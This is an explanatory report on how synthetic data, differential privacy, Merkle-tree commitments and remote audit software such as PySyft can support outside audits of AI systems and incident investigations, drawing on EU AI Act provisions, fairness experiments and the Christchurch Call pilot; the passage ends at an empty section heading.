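# Synthetic data and privacy-preserving computation for auditing AI systems and reporting incidents

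## What audits and incident investigations need from records

An AI audit checks whether an AI system does what its owner claims and whether it harms people. An incident investigation starts with a harm that has already happened and works back to the cause. Both depend on records: the model's training data, the model itself, the results of internal tests, and logs of what the system did in use. Many of these records contain personal information, such as medical histories or job applications, and many are trade secrets. The organisations that hold them are often unwilling to share them, and sometimes the law forbids it.

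Privacy-preserving computation lets an outsider get an answer from data without seeing the data. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones, which an outsider can examine instead. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues argue that such tools, which have already eased trade-offs in data privacy, could also open AI systems to outside scrutiny. How far this works depends a good deal on what the outsider wants to know.

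### The parties

*Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) calls the organisation under examination the auditee and whoever examines it the auditor. A company's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors carry out second-party audits, and independent outsiders such as academics or journalists carry out third-party audits. Third-party auditors usually get the least access. Few legal standards specify what an auditor should receive, so the auditee mostly decides. The paper warns that a company can release poor data and take credit for openness while disparities in its model stay hidden.

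Unlike any of these auditors, a regulator can compel disclosure. The people described in the records also have a stake in an audit, but they rarely have a say in it. To find out whether a product hurt anyone, an auditor often needs data that the product's owner does not have, and some of it is held by organisations that have nothing to do with the AI system. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, a guide from the developers of the remote-audit software PySyft, gives the example of a film service that recommends what people watch before bed but has no data on how they slept.

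Demand for outside audits is rising. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire, by the end of the month, an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement is nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes. Auditors whom the companies choose and hire are also second-party auditors, even if they are called external. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) call for a system closer to financial auditing, in which the government mandates audits and professionals conduct them, following set standards and answering to a public overseer.

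### A triage model and a patient sent home

In an invented case, a company sells a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency. The company trained the model on one million records of past emergency visits, gathered from several hospitals. One night a man with back pain comes to a hospital that uses the model. The model ranks him as low urgency, a nurse sends him home, and the next morning he collapses with a torn artery.

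Now suppose the company claims that its model ranks 2% of seriously ill patients too low, and that the rate is the same for women and men. This is a population claim, meaning a statement about a whole dataset or a model's average behaviour. Checking it takes four counts: the number of seriously ill women, the number of those women the model ranked too low, and the same two numbers for men. No particular patient matters to the result. Audits have usually started with comparisons of this kind. Zaccour and colleagues cite the best-known one, in which the news organisation ProPublica compared true and false positive rates between racial groups for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, and found disparities.

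Suppose instead that the company blames the nurse for typing in the wrong blood pressure, and the hospital insists that the number was right. Each side is making an event claim, a statement about one occurrence. To settle the dispute, an investigator needs the exact input, the version of the model running at the time, the ranking it produced, what the nurse saw on the screen and what she did next. If a faulty update was the cause, the investigator also needs the names of the other patients sent home because of that version's rankings, since some may still be in danger. Event traceability is the ability to follow one occurrence through the records to its inputs, its causes and the people affected.

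Neither kind of claim can replace the other. A model with a true error rate of 2% still fails one seriously ill patient in fifty, so an auditor could confirm the company's figure to three decimal places and learn nothing about that night. An investigator who proved that the model failed this man would learn almost nothing about the rate. Adding random noise, sampling, or even replacing every record with a similar one still lets an auditor estimate the error rate, but any of these changes would prevent an investigator from establishing what the man's blood pressure was.

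Some population questions are also hard to audit because they require extensive access to records. Farley and Lansang imagine an insurer whose AI system sets premiums. An auditor submits test applications and finds, without access to anything private, that people in certain parts of town get higher quotes. To find out why, the auditor needs access to the insurer's systems, and there discovers that the model relies on old data from a time when those areas had more young drivers. Farley and Lansang divide what an audit examines into data, model and deployment. In the triage case, most of the evidence for the error rate is in the data and the model, while most of the evidence about the man is in the deployment.

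### Why the records stay where they are

Bluemke and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to two problems. The copy problem is that whoever receives a copy of information controls it from then on, and no technical barrier stops them from passing it along. The bundling problem is that the fact one party wants to check usually comes attached to others it has no legitimate reason to know, just as a driver's licence that proves someone's age also shows an address. An auditor of the triage model needs sex, diagnosis and urgency rank, but the full record holds much more.

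European data protection law requires organisations to share no more personal data than a task needs. For the most sensitive categories, such as health and ethnicity, the EU's AI Act has contained a narrow exception since 2024 that lets a developer process such data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, will not do the job. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 amendment, restated the exception and extended it to more kinds of AI system. The developer must not give other parties access to the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A private auditor who comes to check the bias test a year later may therefore find that the data used in it cannot be shared or have been deleted.

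Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse auditors access. A model and its training data can be most of what a developer has to sell, and OpenMined observes that even signed confidentiality agreements are almost impossible to enforce once the information is out. Auditors who work without permission face legal risk. Farley and Lansang quote an auditor who collects data from public websites and calls the law the biggest barrier, citing the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

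Intruders can also steal records from the auditor, and the clearest example comes from banking. In February 2025 Microsoft warned the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates US national banks, of unusual activity in its email system. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) confirmed that an intruder had reached emails and attachments containing supervisory information that banks had supplied. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025), in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach*, reported that the hackers had monitored more than 100 accounts for over a year, and that banks routinely send the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses. JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sharing information with the OCC electronically, which a former enforcement lawyer at the agency called "a fundamental breakdown" of its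 authority to examine banks. The banks were objecting to copies leaving their premises rather than to inspection itself, and the OCC's on-site examiners kept their access throughout.

Private firms are no safer. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Ernst & Young reveals data breach following hack on support system*, reported in July 2026 that hackers had taken sensitive customer data from one of the world's largest audit firms. Health records are an especially attractive target once they are gathered in one place. Greig (2026), in *Health data of more than 9.5 million people leaked*, describes the theft of patient data from Aesto, which archives records for hospitals and clinics. The attack affected at least 30 healthcare organisations. An auditor who collected training records from every hospital in the triage case would hold similar data. Bluemke and colleagues call the general problem the recursive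 oversight problem, in which appointing a trusted overseer creates one more party that knows everything and must itself be overseen.

### What European regulators can demand

EU regulators, unlike private auditors, have a legal right to data about high-risk AI systems, the class on which the AI Act puts its heaviest duties. *Annex III* to the Act lists emergency patient triage systems in this class. *Article 74* (European Commission consolidated text, 27 July 2026) requires the developer of a high-risk system to give market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, full access to the system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing datasets. The authorities may ask only for what is relevant and necessary to their task. Where appropriate, and with security safeguards, they can get this access through a programming interface or other remote-access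 tools, so the law already allows them to inspect data without transferring files.

Source code has stronger protection. An authority can get access only if it gives reasons for its request, needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and has already exhausted audits based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Confidentiality rules cover everything the authority obtains.

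The July 2026 amendment left Article 74 unchanged but added a second enforcer alongside the national authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole charge of most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The new Article 75a gives the Office the same access to datasets and source code that national authorities have under Article 74. The Office can also enter premises, copy records, order a company to retain all the data the Office deems necessary, and appoint independent outside auditors to help. A retention order could be very important after an incident, when the relevant logs may otherwise be deleted on schedule. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also obtain information and documentation through the market surveillance authority.

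These powers are broad, but most of them will have little application to high-risk systems for another year. The same amendment postponed the high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A triage model that is on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although developers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The wording of Article 74 also mostly concerns population claims. It refers to the datasets used in development, while the record of what the model did in one patient's case depends on the Act's separate duties to keep logs and report serious incidents.

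### Differential privacy

A legal right to data does nothing about the danger of holding them, and this is where the technical methods come in. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can influence a published answer. Take a dataset $D$ and a second dataset $D'$ that is identical except that one record is missing or extra. A procedure $M$ with some randomness in it is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible answers,

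$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

A smaller ε means stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so adding the man's record to the training data can raise the probability of any given answer by at most about a tenth of its previous value.

The Laplace mechanism is the standard way to make a count $\varepsilon$-differentially private. It adds random noise $x$ to the true count $c$, with density $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}e^{-\varepsilon|x|}$. This density peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides, and the noise has an average size of $1/\varepsilon$. If the count without one record is $c'$, the densities of any answer $y$ under the two datasets differ by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon(|y-c'|-|y-c|)}$. One record changes a count by at most 1, so this factor never exceeds $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires.

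This works well for the company's error rate. Suppose the records include 20,000 seriously ill women and the model ranked 400 of them too low, exactly 2%. At ε = 0.1, the noise has an average size of 10 and stays within 30 about 95% of the time, so an auditor who knows the total would usually see a rate between 1.85% and 2.15%. Each further answer weakens the privacy protection, however, because someone who asked the same question repeatedly could average the noise away. The ε values of successive answers therefore add up, and the privacy budget is the total ε that the data holder will allow across all answers from one dataset.

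The same guarantee is an obstacle to checking an event claim. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether an earlier visit by the man was among the one million training records, and starts at even odds. After one answer at ε = 0.1, the investigator's confidence can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, or 52.5%. This ceiling holds for any mechanism that satisfies the definition of differential privacy. At ε = 5 it rises to 99.3%, but the guarantee then protects the other patients very little. Differential privacy is meant for learning about populations. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which Near, Darais and colleagues wrote for the US standards institute NIST, begins its account of a privacy-preserving analysis with the condition that it reveals useful information about the population. NIST regards the technology as relatively mature, citing its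 use by large companies and the US Census Bureau. It finalised the guidelines in March 2025 because a lack of standards had made vendors' promises hard to judge.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

Differential privacy assumes that the data behind the answer are genuine. Bluemke and colleagues describe the edit problem, in which the holder of a record changes it before passing it on and the recipient cannot tell. After a patient has collapsed, both the hospital and the company have a motive to alter the log.

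A commitment lets a regulator detect whether a company has later altered its data. The company runs the data through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 32 bytes, and gives this hash to the regulator. Nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash, so if the company later produces an altered version, the hashes will not match. The hash does not itself reveal the data, but medical records are often guessable, and an outsider could hash every plausible blood pressure until one matched. To prevent this, in practice the company mixes a random number into each record before hashing it.

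Checking a single hash of a whole dataset requires the whole dataset. A Merkle tree lets an investigator check one record without seeing the others. The company hashes each record with its random number, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. It lodges only the root. To prove later that a particular record was in the dataset, the company shows the record, its random number, and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The investigator hashes the record with its random number, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, hashes again, and repeats this for each level. If the final hash matches the root, the record was in the dataset.

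The proof stays short because every level halves the number of hashes. The triage company's million records need 20 levels, so a proof takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. A billion records need about 30 levels, since $2^{30}$ is just over a billion, so a proof takes about 960 bytes.

A Merkle tree can be used to check one record among a billion, so it suits claims about specific events far better than noisy counts do. But for this to work, the regulator must have received the root before the dispute began. A matching root shows that the record has not changed since that time, but not that the nurse entered the right number. An ordinary tree also does not reveal that the company left a patient out.

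### The other methods

The remaining techniques differ mainly in who sees what:

- Federated computation sends a model or an analysis to each place where data lie, and only results or model updates come back.
- Secure multiparty computation is a protocol by which several parties, say five hospitals, compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs.
- Homomorphic encryption allows calculation directly on encrypted data, at a heavy cost in computing time even for fairly simple tasks.
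- A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else.
- A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that keeps its contents even from the machine's owner, and it can issue an attestation, a signed report of which code and data it ran.
- Synthetic data come from a model fitted to the real records, and an auditor can hold them, browse them and run any test on them, as with an ordinary dataset.

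## Synthetic data as a substitute for audit records

Synthetic data give an auditor more freedom than any other method that leaves the real records with their holder, because the auditor can run tests that nobody planned when the data were made. Zaccour and colleagues note that auditors already use such data, and that the consultancy Deloitte and the non-profit Algorithm Audit both present them as a workable tool. Because no row describes a real person, synthetic data can only help with claims about populations, and whether they do depends on which patterns in the real records they preserve.

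### How a generator makes records

Many generators of synthetic tables follow a scheme called select, measure, generate. Suppose the triage company wants to release a synthetic version of its records, with columns for sex, age, diagnosis, urgency rank and whether that rank was too low.

The select step determines which combinations of values the generator counts. It cannot count them all, because 15 columns with ten possible values each allow $10^{15}$ combinations, far more than there are patients. Instead, it keeps small tables of counts called marginals. A one-way marginal counts the values in one column, such as the number of women and men. A two-way marginal counts pairs of values from two columns, such as the number of women whom the model ranked too low. Generators usually keep all the one-way marginals and only some of the two-way marginals.

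MST, a method that grew out of the winning entry in a 2018 NIST competition, chooses pairs by their mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

Mutual information is zero when two columns are independent, and it rises the more one column reveals about the other. MST links the columns in a tree, a network without loops, and chooses the tree with the largest total mutual information. A tree over 15 columns has 14 links, so the method drops 91 of the 105 possible pairs.

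The measure step adds random noise to every count the generator kept, which uses up the privacy budget. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, set ε = 1 and split it equally between the one-way counts and the pairs. Noise distorts small counts the most. In one small example, the count of black men falls from 13 to 10 and the count of black women from 47 to 46, errors of 23% and 2%.

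In the generate step, the software fits a probability model to the noisy counts as closely as possible, then draws any number of artificial records from it. Drawing more records causes no further privacy loss, because the model is fitted only to the noisy counts.

If two columns have no direct link, the synthetic data relates them only through the chain of links between them, and the relation weakens with each link. For yes-or-no columns the correlations multiply, so two links of 0.3 leave a correlation of 0.09. If nothing connects the columns, the relation disappears. Say the triage model ranks 600 of 20,000 seriously ill women too low (3%), and 200 of 20,000 seriously ill men (1%). A generator that keeps the numbers of women, men and errors, but nothing that ties sex to errors, will produce synthetic patients with an error rate of about 2% in both sexes. That is the rate the company claimed,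 so an auditor using this dataset would wrongly confirm the claim.

Other generators in the same family choose their links differently. PrivBayes lets a column depend on several others, within a limit that tightens as ε falls. AIM chooses links in rounds, using earlier measurements to allocate the rest of the budget. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) calls AIM the current state of the art for private tabular data, but warns that synthetic data guarantee neither privacy nor fairness by default.

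Copulas and generative adversarial networks (GANs) generate records without an explicit list of counts. A Gaussian copula fits each column separately, converts the values to a bell-curve scale and stores the correlations between columns. A GAN has two neural networks, one that makes records and one that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The relationships a GAN has learned are hard to list. CTGAN is a GAN for tables, and CopulaGAN combines the two approaches.

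### What four generators did to known disparities

Zaccour and colleagues tested whether an auditor with synthetic records would reach the same conclusions as one with real records. Their first dataset covers 25,835 people whom the US state of Georgia released on parole between 2013 and 2015, and the model under audit predicts who will reoffend within three years. The second covers 221,702 low-income New York residents, and the model predicts who has public health insurance. A simulated company trained each model on 70% of its dataset and left 30% for the audit. For the parole model, the auditor compared how often the model predicted reoffending for each racial group. For the insurance model, the auditor averaged the differences in true and false positive rates.

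Both models showed fairly small racial disparities, so the researchers also built versions with large disparities by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group and the rest to the other group. To establish the right answers, they repeated each real-data audit over 100 random splits, with resampling, and took the interval that held 95% of the estimates. They then used a Gaussian copula, CTGAN, CopulaGAN and PrivBayes to make 100 synthetic samples each per dataset, with 7,500 records per parole sample and 20,000 per insurance sample.

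In every high-disparity case, fewer than 1% of the estimates from CTGAN, CopulaGAN and PrivBayes fell inside the real interval, and the Gaussian copula's results did not overlap with it. In the low-disparity cases the share was between 3% and 8%, except for PrivBayes on the insurance data, where it was below 1%. The results were almost the same whether the auditor had access to the model's predictions or had to train a replica. A random 3% of the real parole records, about 230 people, gave an estimate inside the interval roughly a fifth of the time, which made it more useful than 7,500 synthetic records.

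These shares alone might exaggerate the problem, because an estimate can miss a narrow interval and still lead to the right verdict. More worryingly, the synthetic data understated every disparity that the real data showed. The copula and the two GANs at least gave different results for small and large disparities, but PrivBayes suggested parity every time, with identical intervals for both. Averaging over more samples would not fix this, since they all err in favour of the company under audit.

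Relabelling people's race according to a model's predictions creates an artificial pattern, which may be harder for a generator to copy than a natural one. But synthetic data also did badly in the low-disparity cases, which used the original labels. The researchers advise against replacing real data with synthetic data in fairness evaluations, and they got much better results from noisy counts.

### An average error below 0.1

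Yuan and Wang come to the opposite conclusion. In their scheme, an auditor receives real records from a trusted source such as a census bureau, immediately makes a synthetic version, and deletes the originals. The auditor can then test any future model on the synthetic version. This would limit the damage from a breach like the OCC's, because an intruder cannot steal records the auditor has deleted.

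They tried five models on three datasets: Adult, with about 30,000 people from the 1994 US census; COMPAS, with about 7,000 defendants; and Diabetes, with about 100,000 patients. For each model they compared women and men on six fairness measures, using real data and the average of 100 synthetic datasets. The average difference between the real and synthetic readings was below 0.1 for every model, and they judge the synthetic data a good approximation on that basis. The results for a random forest that predicts high income on the Adult data show how little this average says:

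| Gap between women and men in | Real data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Share predicted to have a high income (demographic parity) | 0.193 | 0.011 |
| Overall accuracy | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| False positive rate | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| True positive rate | 0.011 | 0.030 |
| Share of high-income predictions that are correct | 0.194 | 0.032 |
| Share of low-income predictions that are correct | 0.110 | 0.030 |

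The shares of women and men predicted to have a high income differ by 19.3 percentage points in the real data but by only 1.1 points in the synthetic data. An auditor who accepted gaps of up to 0.1 (10 percentage points) would flag the model on three measures using the real data and on none using the synthetic data.

The average difference across the six rows is still only 0.078, because half of the real gaps are close to zero and almost any method would get those roughly right. An auditor who ignored the data and wrote zero in every row would have an average error of 0.092 and pass the same test, and would also pass for three of the other four models. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the synthetic data preserve fairness properties.

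The errors can hide a disparity or exaggerate it. On the COMPAS data, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.131 to 0.081, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 0.018 to 0.083. An auditor therefore cannot correct the readings by scaling them all up.

The select step explains how a gap of 0.193 can vanish. The synthetic data is generated before the auditor runs the model on it, so the generator does not fit the model's predictions. If synthetic women and men no longer differ in the characteristics that drive those predictions, the model will treat them much the same. Yuan and Wang used the plain tree method, which picks the strongest links overall, whether or not an auditor will need them. The team that won the NIST competition had added some links by hand, including a joint count of sex, city and income, because it knew that income was the outcome of interest. Yuan and Wang left out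 such additions to keep their method general.

Their remedy is to select the link between the protected group and the true outcome before fitting. They report, without figures, that this made the results more accurate, even for one of the measures that had done worst on COMPAS. The remedy seems right for the triage example, where keeping the joint count of sex and errors would bring back the 3% and the 1%. But for a new model, keeping the link between sex and income may not be enough, because the predictions depend on many other columns, which the generator would tie to sex only through income. Someone must also know the question in advance, which removes much of the freedom that made synthetic data attractive.

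The privacy guarantee may also have a gap. Yuan and Wang examine the real data to choose the links, but they use their whole privacy budget to measure counts, leaving none for that choice.

### Smaller groups lose more

Even a good generator can reproduce some groups' data less accurately than others'. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) tested several generators on nearly 490,000 US census records, with about ten times as many white people as black people. The error measure for each group was the percentage of records that would have to change for the synthetic two-way tables to match the real ones. With AIM at ε = 10, the error was about 2% for white men and women and about 8% for black men and women. With MST, it was 7% to 8% for white people and about 16% for black people.

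Noise explains only part of this, since MST did no better when the researchers turned the noise off. A small group gives the generator fewer records to learn from. The generator also chooses which relationships to model based on the whole population, so it may omit one that matters mainly within a minority. As a result, synthetic data are often least accurate for the group an auditor most wants to examine.

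Andrey and colleagues tried fitting a separate generator to each group. This adds little privacy loss, because each person's record goes into only one generator. At ε = 10, separate generators cut AIM's error for black people from about 8% to about 4.5%. At ε = 1, where the privacy protection is stronger, the error barely changed, and income predictors trained on the synthetic data lost more accuracy for black people than with a single generator.

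### When the platform simulates its own model

An auditor can also go wrong by testing a model on the wrong population. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues trained an income model on Californians and audited it with census records from other states. The true gap between women and men was 0.01, but the estimates were off by 0.13 on average. They take 0.2 as the largest gap a common rule of thumb allows, and with data from any one of six states, the auditor would have wrongly concluded that the model exceeded it.

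They also prove that the error can be as large as the difference between the two populations. For example, a model might treat women and men equally except among people with some trait, for whom it decides purely by sex. If none of the platform's users has the trait but a share α of the auditor's test profiles does, the auditor measures a gap of α when the true gap is zero.

P2NIA, short for privacy-preserving non-iterative auditing, deals with this by having the platform supply the population. The auditor names the group of interest and the number of records wanted. The platform runs its model on some of its own data, so that each record contains the group $A$, the true outcome $Y$ and the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$. It then fits a generator to these labelled records and sends the auditor synthetic ones. The auditor calculates the fairness measures from them and never queries the model.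 (The platform can also randomise the entries of real records instead, at a known rate that the auditor corrects for.)

Unlike in Yuan and Wang's scheme, the prediction is already a column when the generator does its fitting, and the platform instructs the generator to keep the joint counts of $A$, $Y$ and $\hat{Y}$. If each is a yes-or-no value, these form a table of eight counts $n_{ay\hat{y}}$, and every measure in the study comes from that table. The true positive rate for group 1, for example, is

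$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1) = \frac{n_{111}}{n_{111}+n_{110}}.$$

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call the estimates unbiased, given an unlimited number of synthetic records, because the generator preserves all the counts the measures need. This slightly overstates the case, because the platform adds noise to the counts once and drawing more records does not remove it. The measures are also absolute differences, so noise tends to turn a true gap of zero into a small positive one. The claim is reasonable when the noise is small compared with the counts.

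Most of their tests kept it small by setting ε = 10. At that setting, someone who starts at even odds could become up to 99.995% sure that a given person's record is in the data, so the formal guarantee is very weak. The estimates got worse at lower values of ε, and MST and AIM became unstable on the larger of the two datasets. P2NIA beat a conventional outside audit, but that auditor drew every attribute uniformly at random, so implausible profiles, such as a 19-year-old widow with a doctorate, were as likely as any other. A competent auditor would choose more plausible profiles.

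The result depends entirely on the eight counts. The rest of the structure comes from twelve randomly chosen pairs of columns, and an auditor who used them to test, for example, whether age explains a gap between women and men would again run into the problem of missing links. If only the fairness measures are needed, the platform could publish the eight noisy counts without the synthetic records.

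P2NIA also requires the auditor to trust that the platform labelled the records with the model it actually uses, chose a fair sample, and did not adjust the output. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues acknowledge earlier research on how manipulative platforms can defeat a fairness assessment, but their own analysis assumes an honest platform. The triage company could label its records with a fairer model, or leave out its worst hospital, and the generator would reproduce the flattering result. Nobody could detect this by comparing a synthetic record with a real patient.

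P2NIA criticises Yuan and Wang for letting the auditor see real data, since deleting the data later does not undo the disclosure. The criticism is fair on privacy, but Yuan and Wang's auditor gets the data from a source independent of the company that made the model, while in P2NIA the company under audit produces all the evidence.

### Synthetic job applicants in New York

These problems arise under New York City's Local Law 144, which since 2023 has barred employers from using automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by that of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

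The city's rules call for historical data from real applicants, but they allow test data when there is too little history for a statistically meaningful audit. Synthetic applicants can serve as test data. If an audit uses test data, the published summary must explain why the auditor did not use historical data and how the test data was generated.

If the generator of the synthetic applicants fails to reproduce the relation between sex and, for instance, career breaks, the same tool might select 27% of both sexes, and the ratio would rise to 1. If the auditor makes up the applicants without copying a real pool, the result can have the same error as the Californian model tested on people from other states. Readers can't tell how serious either problem is from a summary that only calls the applicants synthetic. They would need to know which relationships the applicant pool preserves.

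### Generator cards

*A Framework for Auditable Synthetic Data Generation* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document called a generator card. Before anyone looks at the real data, the analyst and the data holder agree on a set of statistics that are useful for the task and safe to release, and the generator may use only those. The card records the agreed statistics, their values in the real data, and the generator.

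The data holder can then test whether the generator keeps to the card. Let $\phi(d)$ be the agreed statistics of a dataset $d$, and let $D$ be the real data. An honest generator $G$ satisfies

$$G(d) = G(D) \quad \text{for every } d \text{ with } \phi(d) = \phi(D).$$

Two datasets with the same agreed statistics must produce the same distribution of synthetic records, however much they differ otherwise. To test this, the data holder builds two datasets that match on the agreed statistics and differ as much as possible on the rest, runs the generator several times on each, and finds the direction in which the outputs differ most. The data holder then builds a second pair of datasets that are far apart in that direction and checks whether the outputs still differ by more than chance would explain.

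Houssiau and colleagues tried this on about 570,000 records from the 2011 census of England and Wales. They ran two generators, each in an honest version and a version that secretly used extra statistics. With ten runs per dataset, the test found no significant difference for any honest version and a difference with a p-value below $10^{-32}$ for every dishonest one. They point out that a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because it means only that the data holder found no leak.

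The test also protects the data holder more than the auditor. A generator that ignored the real data would pass, because its output would never change. An auditor needs further assurance that the synthetic records reproduce the values on the card and that those values are true.

The card still helps an auditor by showing which questions the data can answer. In one experiment, the researchers measured the gap between women and men among economically active people in each occupation. Two generators that worked from an agreed set of two-way tables had a typical error of about 0.05. CTGAN's error was 0.17 and PrivBayes's was 0.28, even though PrivBayes ran at ε = 1000, where noise hardly matters. The comparison favours the first two because they had to model only the columns of interest, while the others modelled all 15. That advantage is largely intended, since the proposal is to make synthetic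 data for a stated purpose. The most accurate generator, SynthPop, had an error of 0.005 but failed the honesty test because it used information beyond the agreed tables.

### The AI Act's preference for synthetic data

The AI Act's exception for sensitive data in bias testing makes the quality of synthetic data a legal question. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the exception from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a but kept its central condition. A developer may use sensitive data, which include health and ethnicity but not sex, only where synthetic, anonymised or other data would not be effective. The developer must also record why it needed the sensitive data and why other data would not do.

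The same conditions now apply to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems and models, where a bias could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. In a joint opinion in January 2026, European data protection authorities had recommended that processing under this extension remain strictly necessary and that its scope be clear, according to the National Law Review. Developers can use the exception before the high-risk requirements take effect in December 2027, because lawmakers wanted them to be able to prepare.

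The experiments suggest that many developers could honestly meet the condition. If a standard generator can turn a gap of 0.193 into 0.011, testing on its output is not effective bias detection, and a developer could cite results like these in its records. A generator that keeps the joint counts of group, outcome and prediction can give accurate results for a measure chosen in advance, so an authority might answer that the developer should have used one. But fitting that generator to real records that include people's ethnicity or health is itself processing of sensitive data. Trying synthetic data first therefore does little to avoid such processing if the developer must generate the data itself. It makes more sense when a hospital or a statistics office can supply a suitable synthetic dataset. Even then, privacy law may still apply because, as Zaccour and colleagues warn, synthetic records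 can carry a risk of re-identification.

Article 4a also requires a developer that uses real sensitive data to justify the choice in writing, but it places no such duty on one that uses only synthetic data and finds no bias. A cautious company may well prefer synthetic data for this reason, even though real data gives a more reliable test. Market surveillance authorities could reduce that incentive by asking any developer that relies on synthetic data for a list of the joint counts that the generator preserved and the result of running the same generator on data with a known disparity.

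## Remote questions answered with noisy statistics

An auditor who already knows which counts matter can get them without synthetic records. The auditor can send a program to the company's own server, where it runs on the real records and returns only the result, with some noise added to protect the people in the data. This measures disparities in the real records rather than in a generator's output. But the auditor has to request each result, and the company can refuse.

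### Code written against mock data

PySyft, OpenMined's software for remote audits, works this way. In the triage case, the company would start a server and load the log of the model's rankings, along with a mock copy that has the same columns, size and data types but invented values. The auditor would download the mock copy and use it to write and test a program, such as one that counts the seriously ill women and men whom the model ranked too low. Error rates computed from the mock copy would be meaningless, but the auditor only needs it to check that the code runs.

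The auditor then submits the code. Someone at the company reads it, tries it on the mock data, and approves it, refuses it or asks for changes. Once the company approves, the auditor can download the result and nothing else. In OpenMined's tutorial, the owner runs the auditor's code on the real log, looks at the result, and approves the request by depositing it for the auditor to collect. The company therefore knows the answer before it decides whether to release it.

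*Syft 0.5* (2021), a paper on an early version of the software, describes approving requests either by hand or by an automatic policy. Meeting notes from TensorFlow (2022), Google's machine-learning project, outline a possible automatic policy that would require every answer to be differentially private, cap the privacy budget, and scan the code for suspicious operations such as reading the file system.

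The older ways of giving outsiders access are slower or more limited. At the US government's statistical research data centres, researchers with special sworn status enter a building without their own electronics, write their analysis on a secure computer and leave without the results. An employee later reviews the project, runs the code and sends them the output. A company can instead build a programming interface for outsiders, but outsiders can then ask only the questions its engineers planned for.

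### The Christchurch Call pilot

The main public trial of remote audits grew out of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist content online. New Zealand and France launched it after a gunman murdered 51 people at two Christchurch mosques in 2019 and streamed the attack on Facebook. In September 2022 the Call's leaders announced an initiative to study how recommendation algorithms affect what people see. New Zealand, the United States, Microsoft and Twitter backed it, and OpenMined built the software. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, the first phase ended in November 2023, after four outside researchers had queried data at LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion.

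LinkedIn provided about 70 million rows, according to OpenDP, the project whose software added the noise. Each row described the top-ranked post in one user's feed during one session. Beers and Toner (2025) explain in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Dailymotion's data linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it. The first researcher collected descriptive statistics from both platforms so that the others could build on them.

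The researchers found that Dailymotion's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. They also found that LinkedIn spread recommendations more evenly than Dailymotion, where the top 10% of videos received 75% of them, according to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*. Another analysis examined how LinkedIn distributed job postings across industries. Outsiders could hardly have worked out these facts about live systems from the public sites. But none of the findings concerns extremist content, the reason for the initiative. LinkedIn's rows also covered only the top post in each session, so the researchers could not see what else the feed had offered.

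Much of the delay came before anyone wrote a query. GPAI's *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, a report from an intergovernmental AI partnership, describes a year of discussions with several companies, often with governments as go-betweens, before the pilot was announced. Beers and Toner say the remote set-up then avoided an extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the data. The UK case study lists companies' ability to review submitted code at their own pace as a benefit, though this could keep auditors waiting. It also warned that PySyft was not yet ready for pilots on private data without OpenMined's help.

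### Searching a training set unseen

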